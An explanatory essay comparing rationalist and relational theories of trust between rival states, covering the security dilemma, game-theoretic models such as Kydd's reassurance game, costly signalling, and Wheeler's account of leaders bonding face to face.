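# Rationalist and relational theories of trust between rival states

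## What it means for one rival state to trust another

Tuomas Forsberg, in the closing chapter of Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma's *Trust in International Relations* (2018), describes trust as a belief, short of certainty, that the other side will do what it should, or at least does not intend to cheat or cause harm. Most international relations scholars seem to share this definition, but some treat trust as an estimate of a rival's motives that a government revises as evidence comes in, while others treat it as a bond that particular leaders form by meeting.

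The same volume dates sustained work on the subject to the 2000s. Before then, realists, who explain world politics by states' pursuit of power and security, mostly took the absence of trust for granted and saw little in it to study.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Scholars say that states live under anarchy, by which they mean only that no authority above states can make laws for them and enforce them. A government whose rival breaks a treaty has to look after itself, whereas a person whose business partner breaks a contract can go to court. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that anarchy can leave every state worse off than it needs to be, even if all of them are content with what they have. Every government knows that a policy of cooperation that brings large benefits if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not.

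Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes its neighbors less safe. A householder can bar the windows and avoid dark streets without threatening anyone, but states have few such measures. Because neighbors respond in kind, states that want only security can still end up in an arms race or a war, a problem known as the security dilemma.

Jervis's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain depended on trade and needed a fleet large enough to keep the shipping lanes open. But a fleet of that size could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British concluded that it could only be a weapon against them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas for Britain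 "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin." Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its navy for use against Britain, but the British overlooked that the Royal Navy could already stop Germany's trade and cut off its colonies, whether or not anyone in London meant to threaten them.

More recent disputes show the same failure to see how one's own conduct looks from outside. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, cite an exchange over Taiwan at the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defense conference in Singapore. The American defense secretary said that US policy had not changed but China's had. His Chinese counterpart said that Taiwanese separatists and outside forces, not the mainland, were altering the status quo. Each government may well have believed its own account.

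### Two games

Two games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, help clarify what a suspicious government suspects. Each game has two players, who can each cooperate or defect.

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. Jervis applies the game to arms policy, where cooperating means disarming and defecting means keeping or building weapons. Each cell below gives the outcome's rank for state A, then for state B, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

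| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Both states prefer mutual disarmament to every other outcome, including arming while the other disarms. But disarming alone is each state's worst outcome, so a state that doubts its partner will arm. Once one state voices doubt, the other has reason to expect it to arm, and so has reason to arm first.

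The prisoner's dilemma differs in the order of the top two outcomes.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each state would most like to be armed while the other is disarmed. Each does better by arming whatever the other does, so in a single round both arm and both get their third-best outcome. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that felt sure of its rival's cooperation would still do better by exploiting it.

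A real government does not know which table describes its rival. Game theorists call a state's underlying preferences its type, which the state knows but its rival cannot see. A benign type ranks the outcomes as in the stag hunt, and a hostile type ranks them as in the prisoner's dilemma. Acemoglu and Wolitzky include both types in their model of the security dilemma, calling them normal and bad, and measure a state's trust by the probability it assigns to its rival being benign. Some other authors use "security dilemma" for games like the prisoner's dilemma, which obscures the role of trust, since no amount of trust would help in those games.

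Their payoffs allow a simple calculation. Give a benign state 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Give it *g*, a number below 1, for defecting against a cooperator, and −*l* for cooperating with a defector. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival being benign, and suppose for now that a benign rival would cooperate. Cooperation is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average, and defection is worth *pg*. Cooperation comes out ahead when

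*p* ≥ *l* / (1 − *g* + *l*).

With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 1, the state needs to be about 67% sure of its rival. If the loss from betrayal, *l*, rises to 4, it needs to be about 89% sure. The more a state would lose from betrayal, the more trust it needs. A benign rival makes the same calculation about the state, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if either side's trust falls low enough, both end up defecting, even if both are peaceable.

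Jervis had made the point about losses in words, using the American debate over a crash program to develop the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was close to certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. The two sides could have held the same view of Soviet motives and still disagreed about the bomb.

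Governments can also leave mutual cooperation out of the payoff table, which gives them little reason to ask whether a rival can be trusted. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built. He concluded that Britain should build, but never mentioned the fourth case, in which neither side built and both saved their money.

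*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of the problem they are used to illustrate, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences people ascribe to it. Governments bargain, make partial concessions and negotiate again later, and neither game's payoff table represents this. The tables still compactly show what one government fears about another's preferences, which is most of what an account of trust needs from them.

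### Punishment, inspection and shared interest

Rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. Jervis lists conditions that make cooperation more likely, and most of them concern payoffs: larger gains from working together, smaller losses from being cheated, smaller gains from cheating, and greater losses from mutual hostility. Only one, a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate, relates to trust, and a state can have that expectation for other reasons.

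Fear of punishment is the most familiar reason rival states cooperate without trust. If two states expect to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each may refrain from cheating today because the other would retaliate tomorrow. Nuclear deterrence works in a similar way, since a government refrains from attacking for fear of retaliation. If a hostile state would behave just as well in the same position, its partner is relying on the threat and doesn't need to believe anything about the other state's motives.

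Philosophers draw a related distinction between trust and reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most regard trust as reliance plus some further factor, though they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier distinguished the two by what happens when they fail. Someone whose alarm clock fails is disappointed, but someone whose friend fails them on purpose is betrayed. On this account, trusting someone requires accepting some exposure to betrayal.

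Inspection is hard to reconcile with trust because monitoring and constraining a partner reduces the exposure that trust involves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* suggests that, past some threshold, more monitoring means less trust. Where that threshold lies, and whether monitoring rules out trust altogether, is still an open question among philosophers, and the article lists it among the basic problems in defining trust. The question matters for arms control because a treaty with inspectors may be a sign of growing trust or a substitute for it.

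Keating and Ruzicka (2014), in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, ask how an outsider could tell that one state trusts another. Scholars had looked for cooperation, talk of trust, or a calculated acceptance of vulnerability. Keating and Ruzicka argue that, by those signs, the relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union would wrongly count as trusting. They propose looking at hedging, meaning the precautions a state keeps up in case its partner lets it down. A state that drops its hedges, or never adopts any, probably trusts its partner, and they find such a relationship developing in the alliance between the United States and Japan. Forsberg thinks hedging is a better indicator than cooperation but warns against relying on it too heavily, because a missing precaution does not prove trust and a government may keep one up without distrusting anybody.

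Shared interest is harder to separate from trust, and some thinkers do not want to separate them. But trust cannot consist only of shared interest, because the stag hunters agree completely on the best outcome and still may not get it. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, offered a more careful version of the shared-interest view, in which A can trust B when B counts A's interests among its own because it wants their relationship to continue. This fits diplomacy rather well. The Stanford entry objects with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff decently only because he wants to keep them near him as objects of his fantasies. He is reliable and has every reason to keep the relationship going, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

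The chapter *Terms of trust* describes a gap between the risk a party faces and the risk it will accept for its own advantage. Penalties, inspections and common interests narrow the gap by reducing the risk, so that cooperation becomes prudent. A party can also leave the risk as it is and bridge the gap with something other than prudence, such as empathy or fairness. The chapter calls only this second approach trust.

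That definition already leans toward one of the two views in dispute, because its wording rules out the idea that trust could be a sound bet on a rival's motives. Philosophers call that idea a risk-assessment view, on which A trusts B whenever A judges the risk of relying on B to be low. Its critics object that it cannot distinguish trust from reliance. Forsberg is aware of this objection but would keep the calculating kind of trust, at least as a baseline for comparing the others.

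### Who trusts whom, to do what

People rarely trust anyone completely. Hardin described trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. I may trust a neighbor with my house keys but not with my secrets, and states can be just as selective. Forsberg suggests that the European members of NATO, the Western military alliance, may have trusted the United States on security but not on the environment. The statement "Washington does not trust Beijing" is therefore incomplete without the action that Washington doubts Beijing will take.

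The first two places, who trusts and who is trusted, need specifying as well. "Washington" can mean a president, a set of officials and agencies, or the whole country with its voters and legislature, and these may differ in how much they trust. In the same volume as Forsberg's chapter, Ville Sinkkonen describes relations between the United States and Egypt, where fairly high trust among elites has coexisted with strong distrust in society at large. Who holds office also changes, and Jervis observed that decision makers, however sincere, cannot bind their successors, so even a correct reading of the people now in office may not apply to those who replace them.

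Scholars also dispute whether a state can trust in the way a person can. According to the Stanford entry, most philosophers think that talk of trust in groups or governments makes sense only if such trust shares the important features of trust between people. Ruzicka and Keating (2015), in *Going global*, caution that the international environment differs in structure from the personal and domestic relations on which most research about trust has concentrated. Forsberg writes that it is not always clear how a state could trust except as a sum of individuals, but that the individuals who act for a state often think on its behalf, and its agencies can develop their own habits of trust or suspicion.

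### Two views, and the question of transfer

On the rationalist view, trust is the probability one state assigns to another preferring to return cooperation rather than exploit it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd gave this view its best-known mathematical form. Words alone do little to change the probability, because a hostile state can say friendly things as easily as a benign one. A costly signal changes it because a hostile state would be less willing to send one. Trust in this sense need not depend on the leaders' feelings about each other, and a government could in principle come to trust a rival whose leader it had never met.

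On the relational view, trust between enemies is a bond that leaders form through personal contact, and it goes beyond any calculation of risk. Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* argues that researchers had looked for the sources of trust in the state and in the individual but had neglected what happens between two people. A review of the same title (van de Wetering, 2018) outlines the sequence Wheeler proposes. Leaders first calculate the risk, each expecting on balance not to come to harm. If they meet face to face, they may come to identify with each other's interests and see each other as human beings, which Wheeler calls bonding. In the final stage, suspension, they set aside their remaining doubts and act as if betrayal will not happen, though it still could.

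The two views lead to different expectations about whether trusting a rival to do one thing extends to trusting it to do another. The United States and China have held official talks on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and they also face each other over nuclear weapons, biological dangers such as engineered pathogens, and climate change. If the AI talks produced some trust, that trust would transfer if it made cooperation on one of the other issues more likely. A belief about a rival's general character might carry over, while a belief about its conduct on one issue might not. A bond between two leaders could help on any issue they negotiate in person, but be of little use to officials who negotiate without them. The payoffs may also change with the issue. The same two states could face a stag hunt over preventing accidental nuclear war and something nearer to a prisoner's dilemma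 over cutting emissions, where each gains from the other's cuts whether or not it makes its own.

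## Trust as a belief about the other side's motives

A peaceable government that needs to be 50% sure its rival is also peaceable, and is only 20% sure, will not cooperate. Friendly words from the rival are unlikely to change its mind, but Andrew Kydd's work explains how actions might. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) criticized scholars who blamed mistrust for failures of cooperation but often neglected the steps that states can take to reassure each other. He developed a theory of those steps, which he expanded in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In this theory, two wary states should first cooperate on something small enough to risk but large enough that a hostile state would rather cheat.

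### The reassurance game

Kydd's model has two states, each benign or hostile and unsure of the other's type. A state's trust in its rival is written *t*. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in a laboratory in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. They give both states the same initial *t* and report that Kydd's main results do not depend on this assumption.

The states play two rounds. In the first, they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and their payoffs are multiplied by a number α, the stakes. Each state then sees what the other did, revises its trust, and chooses again at full stakes. The first round matters a fifth as much as the second if α is 0.2, and more than the second if α is above 1.

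Yoder and Haynes paid their subjects in fractions of a dollar, and their payoffs are convenient for working through the model. These are the full-stakes payoffs to one state:

| Outcome | Benign type | Hostile type |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It defects, the rival cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It cooperates, the rival defects | 0 | 0 |

A hostile state always defects in the last round, as it would in a single prisoner's dilemma.

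If the states met only once, a benign state that expected a benign rival to cooperate would earn *t* on average by cooperating and (1 + *t*)/3 by defecting. With these payoffs, it would cooperate only if *t* were at least 1/2.

An earlier round helps if it moves *t*. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes how far it should move. If benign states always cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do so with probability *h*, a state that sees its rival cooperate should revise its trust to

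*t*′ = *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)*h*).

Suppose a state's trust starts at 1/3 and its rival cooperates in the first round. If hostile states always cooperate in that round, *h* is 1 and trust stays at 1/3, because the rival has done what any state would do. If hostile states cooperate half the time, trust rises to 1/2, just enough for cooperation in the second round. If they never cooperate, trust rises to 1. A friendly act therefore raises trust more when hostile states are more reluctant to imitate it.

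### When a benign state can reveal itself

If benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, each state learns the other's type. In the second round, two benign states cooperate and every other pair defects. This pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that neither type would gain by behaving differently, only if benign states find the first-round risk worth taking and hostile states would lose more than they would gain by imitating benign ones.

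Cooperating early raises the expected second-round payoff of both types by 2*t*/3. With probability *t* the rival is benign, and an early cooperator then gets 1 in the second round, while an early defector would get 1/3. A benign state gets the 1 through mutual cooperation, and a hostile state gets it by betraying its rival.

They pay different prices for it. A hostile state that cooperates in the first round gives up α/3 whatever happens, because it gets 2α/3 where it could have had α from a cooperative rival, or nothing where it could have had α/3 from a defector. A benign state also loses α/3 if its rival defects, but it gains α/3 if its rival cooperates, since it likes mutual cooperation better than cheating. Its average cost is

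(1 − *t*)α/3 − *t*α/3 = (1 − 2*t*)α/3.

That is less than α/3 for any *t* above zero, which is why a benign state will always accept a larger first-round stake than a hostile one here. The hostile state declines to imitate when α/3 is at least 2*t*/3, or α ≥ 2*t*. The benign state accepts the risk when (1 − 2*t*)α/3 is at most 2*t*/3. For *t* below 1/2, the two conditions together are

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

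Once *t* reaches 1/2 the benign state expects to lose nothing by cooperating, and the upper limit disappears.

With trust at 1/3, the window in which only the benign state cooperates early runs from α = 0.67 to α = 2. At α = 1, a benign state loses 0.11 on average by cooperating early and a hostile state loses 0.33. The prize is worth 0.22 to both, so only the benign state cooperates. If α falls to 0.4, the hostile state's loss drops to 0.13, and it also cooperates in order to look benign. If α rises to 3, the benign state's loss reaches 0.33, and neither state cooperates.

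The calculation assumes that a state that defects in the first round loses any chance of cooperation in the second, because its rival concludes that it is hostile. In a separating equilibrium, Bayes' rule requires this inference, since only hostile states defect. But the inference would be wrong about a benign state that defected out of fear. If rivals made allowances for fear, the penalty for defecting would be smaller, and benign states would have less reason to risk cooperating in the first round.

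### When the first round teaches little

Outside the window, one of three other patterns appears. The conditions below apply to the same payoffs and match Yoder and Haynes's predictions for the 18 combinations of trust and stakes in their experiment, except in cases exactly on a boundary.

| Pattern | Conditions | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | α ≥ 2*t* and, if *t* < 1/2, α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) | Benign cooperate, hostile defect | Benign pairs cooperate |
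| Cooperative pooling | *t* ≥ 1/2, α < 2*t* | Everyone cooperates | Benign cooperate, hostile defect |
| Mixed | *t* < 1/2, α < 2*t* | Benign cooperate, hostile sometimes do | Benign sometimes cooperate |
| Competitive pooling | *t* < 1/2, α > 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) | Everyone defects | Everyone defects |

In cooperative pooling, both benign and hostile states cooperate in the first round, so neither side learns anything about the other's motives. Benign states still trust each other enough to cooperate in the second round, and hostile states exploit this by defecting then, when more is at stake. Because no state defects in the first round, Bayes' rule can't determine what a rival would believe about a state that did. The model assumes that the rival would think it hostile.

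If trust is below 1/2, hostile states cannot all cooperate early in order to cheat later. If they all did, early cooperation would reveal nothing about a state's motives, benign states would defect in the second round, and hostile states would have no one to cheat. So hostile states cooperate early only some of the time, which leaves early cooperation partly credible. Benign states respond by cooperating some of the time in the second round, and some of them get cheated at full stakes.

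At every level of trust, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone defects in both rounds, because a state that is certain the other will defect cannot do better by cooperating alone. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other and would both gain from cooperation. Yoder and Haynes do the same and add that a state that cooperates in the first round also shows its partner what to expect in the second. This choice is reasonable, but it means the model largely assumes that benign states can coordinate once they trust each other's motives.

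### Too cheap or too dangerous

Offensive realists, who hold that anarchy pushes even secure great powers to compete for more power, think this kind of reassurance rarely if ever works. John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato are the best-known defenders of the view that governments cannot be confident of each other's intentions and must plan for the worst. Rosato's book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) argues that the information needed for such confidence is extremely hard to get, even in cases that others cite as examples of mutual trust, such as Germany and Russia under Bismarck and Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906. The International Security policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* applies similar reasoning to the present.

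Rosato and Evan Montgomery make what Yoder and Haynes call the Goldilocks argument against costly signals. Restraint leaves even a benign state open to attack. If a state is insecure or suspicious, any gesture big enough to impress its rival is too dangerous to make. If exploitation is difficult or unlikely, the gesture is safe but uninformative, because a hostile state can safely make it too, and will do so to hide its aims until a better opportunity comes.

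Both problems arise in Kydd's model, where a stake above the window produces competitive pooling and a stake below it lets hostile states imitate benign ones. He replies that some stake always lies within the window. Benign states can cooperate, he wrote in 2005, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with," because they can choose a first step small enough for their level of trust. Yoder and Haynes argue that this defeats offensive realism as a theory of rational states, since a rational government cannot ignore an informative signal and assume the worst. They allow that offensive realism may still describe how people behave, and their own subjects cooperated less than the model predicts, especially when trust was low. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues continued the theoretical debate in *Correspondence* (2015), a reply to an article by Rosato on the "inscrutable intentions" of great powers.

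The reply works for the payoffs above, but the window it relies on gets very small.

| Initial trust *t* | Lowest stake that works | Highest stake that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

Both limits fall as trust falls. The upper one falls because a benign state expects betrayal and will risk less. The lower one falls because a hostile state expects less chance of finding a benign partner to cheat later, so a smaller sacrifice now is enough to deter it. The distance between the limits, 4*t*²/(1 − 2*t*), also shrinks, roughly with the square of trust. Two states that give the opening and later exchanges equal weight (α = 1) can't separate unless *t* is at least 1/4.

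So Kydd is right that a suitable stake exists, but the critics have reason to doubt that anybody could find it. Suppose a diplomat puts mutual trust at 0.10 when both governments are in fact acting on 0.13. The diplomat will look for an agreement with stakes between 0.20 and 0.25. The true window starts at 0.26, so a hostile state would find it worthwhile to imitate a trustworthy one in any of those agreements. Real governments cannot measure *t* or α, and could hardly notice an error of three percentage points. Yoder and Haynes mention the shrinking range of suitable stakes in a footnote, and conclude from it that failures at low trust are unsurprising.

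The low end of the table is also odd because, with trust at 0.10, an exchange worth a fifth of the main one is supposed to raise each side's trust to certainty in a single step. That follows if every hostile state calculates correctly. A government that thought its rival might be patient, or confused about the stakes, would raise its estimate by much less.

The claim that a suitable stake always exists also depends on how much hostile states want to cheat. In the payoffs above, exploiting a rival is worth as much to a hostile state as mutual cooperation is to a benign one. If the value of exploitation rises from 1 to 4/3 and nothing else changes, a hostile state will imitate a benign one unless α is at least 3*t*/(1 + *t*). With trust at 0.10, that minimum is 0.27, which is more than the 0.25 that a benign state will accept. No stake separates the types once trust falls below 1/8. Kydd's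 2000 article says reassurance is possible on the condition that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. That seems a fair assumption about many rivalries, but a state with very large ambitions might take considerable risks to disguise them.

Much of the disagreement is about what a government should infer when reassurance fails. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) quotes Kydd's view that the "natural interpretation" is that at least one party was hostile all along. This would follow if the stakes were always set at a level where only hostile states defect, but not if benign states often defect too. In that case, defection is evidence of hostility but far from proof. Suppose hostile states always defect and benign ones defect 40% of the time, through fear or misjudgment. A government that starts out 50% confident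 that its rival is benign should lower that to about 29% after seeing it defect.

### Kinds of costly signal

In the model, cooperation exposes a benign state to loss, and this exposure creates the upper limit on the stakes. A signal that imposed losses only on hostile states would remove the limit, and with it the offensive realists' dilemma. Whether such signals exist depends partly on the forms those losses can take.

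James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes his definitions, which he wrote with threats in mind. A state sinks costs when it takes an action that is costly at once, whatever happens later. It ties its hands when it makes backing down more costly, but it bears that cost only if it backs down. A government that fortifies a disputed border is mostly sinking costs. A government that publicly vows to defend the border is tying its hands, because voters may punish it for breaking the vow.

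Quek divides the distinction between sunk and tied costs into two questions, when the state pays and whether the amount depends on what it does next. Combining the answers gives four kinds of cost, including two new ones. "Installment costs" fall due later regardless of what the state does, like the upkeep of an American nuclear base abroad once it has been built. "Reducible costs" are paid at the start, but the state can recover some of them by carrying out its threat or promise. In Quek's experiments, when costs were sunk, tied or paid in installments, people found low-cost signals no more credible than free ones, and only high-cost signals persuaded them. With reducible costs, even a low cost made a signal more credible.

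Yoder argues that tying hands works much better for threats than for reassurance. In theory it should reassure well, because a state is punished only if it breaks its promise, so an honest state could safely make the largest promise available and a dishonest one could not. But while leaders who back down from a threat look weak and the public may punish them, the public is less likely to object when a leader breaks a promise of restraint to a disliked rival. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished such reversals less than abandoned threats, or not at all. Kydd had suggested that a government could bind itself by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology, but that would also restrain it against other countries, including dangerous ones, so it would have drawbacks even for a benign state.

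Most of the reassurance signals that scholars have proposed are military. Yoder lists four from the work of Kydd and Charles Glaser: cutting forces unilaterally, passing up easy chances to expand, signing arms control agreements, and avoiding offensive weapons even when they are the most efficient option. All four reduce a state's ability to attack, which a hostile state should mind more than a benign one. They can also leave a state weaker against its rival or third parties, which a benign state minds too.

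Defensive weapons illustrate how hard it is to find a signal that burdens hostile states but not benign ones. Glaser argues that a state that wants only security can buy weapons that protect it without threatening anyone, while a state planning conquest needs offensive ones. This works only if observers can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, and with the leading weapons of any period they often can't. Even when they can, a benign state that sticks to defense gets less security for its money if offense is the better value. If defense is the better value, a benign state gives up nothing by buying it, but many hostile states will buy it too. Montgomery argues, and Yoder accepts, that only the most aggressive states would still choose offense and reveal their motives.

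Arms control poses a similar problem, because a hostile state might also sign a treaty that restricts both sides equally if it expects to gain from it. A state that wants to prove its good intentions therefore has to accept terms that favor its rival. The inspections that make a treaty enforceable also expose each side's weak points to the other.

States can also send economic and institutional signals, for instance by helping to support the international order that a rival prefers. But a state may be tempted to leave this to others if they will support the order anyway. In the late nineteenth century, the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained open trade. The British could not easily tell whether the Americans objected to an open world economy or were only letting Britain bear the burden of supporting it. Yoder concludes that reassuring a rival is possible but generally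 harder than convincing it that one will fight.

### When one side is rising

Kydd's states are as strong in the second round as in the first, except for what they lose by being cheated. Rivalries often involve a state whose power is growing, and Yoder argues that this makes friendly behavior harder to interpret. Other states want to know the rising state's intentions because they will be more exposed to it in future. But while it is weak, it has good reasons to behave well whatever it wants, since stronger rivals could punish it and their opposition might stop its rise. A hostile rising state therefore resembles the greedier state in the calculation above, because it has more to gain later and so more reason to give up gains now for a good reputation.

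Yoder's main example is China in the early 2000s, when it worked with American-led institutions and had not yet tried to overturn much. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same, because cooperation let it avoid containment and grow its economy. This meant that a friendly China could not easily have proved its intentions. The United States settled on competitive hedging, which fell well short of preventive war but still left both countries somewhat worse off.

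Formal models of shifting power, several of them by Yoder and Haynes, give results between Kydd's and Rosato's. Signals are usually informative enough to prevent all-out preventive war between states with compatible goals. When the power shift is large, though, signals often don't fully distinguish these states from those with incompatible goals, and some wasteful conflict short of war remains.

A declining state can reduce a hostile rising state's incentive to pretend to be benign. It might impose limited containment whatever the rising state does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending. Or it can withdraw from a region and watch. A hostile state that no longer faces much resistance there has less reason to hide its aims, so the declining state learns about them while it is still strong enough to respond. Both strategies require large sacrifices to gain information, and a benign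 rising state might well take containment as a sign of hostility.

All of these models treat a state's type as fixed. The rival learns about it but doesn't change it. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* drops this assumption and examines what happens if dealing with another state can change what a government wants. Constructivists, who think interaction shapes states' identities, have long argued that it can. If so, a friendly act not only provides evidence about the rival but may also help make it friendly.

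## Trust as a bond between leaders

Nicholas Wheeler thinks that dealing with a rival can change what a leader wants, mainly when the two leaders meet in person. In Kydd's theory, states learn about each other by watching what the other side does, while Wheeler focuses on what leaders learn face to face. In a few cases, he thinks, they come to care about each other's security and stop calculating the odds of betrayal. Wheeler had earlier put more hope in a "leap in the dark," a dramatic conciliatory gesture by one side, but van de Wetering notes that he had shifted his emphasis to face-to-face meetings by the time of *Trusting Enemies* (2018).

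### Seeing that the other side may be afraid

Wheeler's sequence starts with an attitude that he and Ken Booth named security dilemma sensibility in 2008. A leader who has it can see that an adversary may be arming out of fear, and that the leader's own actions may have caused that fear. Sir Edward Grey showed little of it when he told Edward VII that a strong German fleet was a menace and a strong British one was not. The sensibility requires a leader to take seriously the possibility that the rival is peaceful, but not to conclude that it is.

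*Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) describes two habits of mind that get in the way of trust between leaders. Leaders who are sure of their own peaceful intentions tend to assume that the other side is sure of them too, so they see any arming by that side as aggressive. Leaders can also decide that a rival is a threat because of what it is, such as a communist state or a theocracy, and then nothing it does will count in its favor.

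In *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019), a debate about his book *Trusting Enemies*, Wheeler explained that he and Marcus Holmes now treat security dilemma sensibility as a matter of degree. Leaders vary in how much of it they have and in how much they believe the other leader has. Wheeler and Holmes expect more of it in people who pay close attention to how others see them and in people willing to act on intuition, since a leader often has little else to go on. Ronald Reagan, for example, had a hunch that he could calm a Soviet leader's fears if he got him alone in a room.

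Wheeler's tentative example is Donald Trump's decision to suspend military exercises with South Korea after he met Kim Jong-un in Singapore in June 2018. Trump called the exercises "very provocative," as North Korea had long described them. He also said that stopping them would save a lot of money, so the example is ambiguous. The intuition can be wrong, and Wheeler warns that acting on it is dangerous if the other leader does mean harm.

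### Meeting, bonding and suspension

A leader can hold this intuition for years without knowing whether the other side shares it. Wheeler thinks a face-to-face meeting is the best way to find out, because it gives each leader an "index" of the other's trustworthiness. He takes the term from Jervis, who used it for behavior that observers believe because they think it is too closely tied to a person's real intentions to be faked. A costly signal is credible because a hostile state would not want to send it, whereas a hostile leader supposedly couldn't produce an index. In a meeting, the index comes from tone of voice, expression and manner as well as words.

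If both leaders have the sensibility and each forms a good impression of the other, they can begin to bond. Identifying with the other's interests, in Wheeler's sense, means that each leader wants the other country's security for its own sake. They may still disagree about policy, and can argue bitterly over how to end an arms race even when both want it to end safely.

When the bond between two leaders grows strong enough, they reach suspension, meaning they stop calculating whether the other has good intentions and is being honest. A leader may still doubt his counterpart's ability to deliver, for example if he trusts the counterpart's word completely but isn't sure the counterpart's generals will go along.

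Wheeler borrows here from work on trust in intimate relationships, and an everyday case shows why he thinks suspension differs in kind from assigning a high probability to someone's trustworthiness. A woman who leaves her house keys with her sister doesn't estimate the chance of theft. If asked, she might put it at 1 in 1,000, but she didn't use that number to decide.

The difference should show when the stakes rise. In the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, with *g* at 0.5, a benign state that would lose 4 from betrayal had to be 89% sure of its rival before it cooperated. If it would lose 20, it has to be about 98% sure. A calculating leader who is 95% sure will cooperate in the first case and refuse in the second, while a leader who has suspended calculation will cooperate in both.

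Few leaders reach suspension. Wheeler says that bonding short of it can coexist with calculation. His example is George H. W. Bush, who left his 1989 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta thinking well of him but spent the next months wondering whether Gorbachev would use force in the Baltic republics.

### Why friendly signals go unread

In Kydd's model, friendly acts produce trust. Wheeler's most ambitious claim is that enemy leaders usually have to form a bond first, because without one they don't recognize each other's friendly acts as friendly.

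He has good psychological grounds for this. In the 1960s the political scientist Ole Holsti described an "inherent bad faith" model of an adversary. People who hold it attribute the adversary's hostile acts to its nature and its friendly acts to circumstances, so they see a concession as a trick or a sign of weakness.

In terms of Bayes' rule, such a leader believes that a hostile state would be nearly as likely as a benign one to make the gesture. In the earlier example, trust rose from 1/3 to 1/2 after a friendly act that hostile states would make half the time. If the leader thinks they would make it 90% of the time, trust rises only to 0.36. This leader is still applying the rule correctly. Kydd's model derives the likelihood that a hostile state would make the gesture from payoffs that both sides know. In practice, each government has to estimate that likelihood itself, and a government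 facing an old enemy will estimate it to be high.

Wheeler's main illustration is Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977. The Egyptian president traveled to a country still formally at war with his own and recognized it before its parliament. Few signals could be costlier, yet the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not take it as proof of peaceful intent, and the two countries needed Jimmy Carter's mediation to reach a treaty.

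Janice Gross Stein, one of the reviewers in the Jervis and colleagues exchange, draws the opposite lesson from the same visit. She says most of Israel's senior leaders read Sadat correctly and, for the first time, began to consider returning the Sinai in exchange for recognition. Sadat and Begin disliked each other intensely and rarely met, but through two years of hard bargaining they reached an agreement that has lasted for decades.

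Stein and Wheeler could both be right about the facts, since Begin may have doubted what his colleagues believed. If so, the case counts against the stronger version of Wheeler's claim, because a costly act changed the minds of enough people around a skeptical leader to make a lasting peace possible, even though the two leaders never formed a bond.

More broadly, Stein argues that Wheeler's theory requires too much. The leaders need the right sensibility, a meeting, a bond and a change in how they see themselves, and a failure at any point seems to stop the process. Only one of the three cases in his book, Reagan and Gorbachev, ended in both a bond and an agreement. She says the argument may be "elegant but largely irrelevant." Wheeler replies that partial bonds matter too. This makes the theory apply to more cases but also makes it less distinctive, because a leader who has a partial bond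 and keeps calculating looks a lot like one who has simply raised his estimate of the other's trustworthiness.

### Reading intentions face to face

Wheeler's argument that meetings can build trust between leaders depends on people being able to learn something about each other's intentions face to face. Most international relations theorists have doubted that they can, since a leader can lie as easily in person as in writing.

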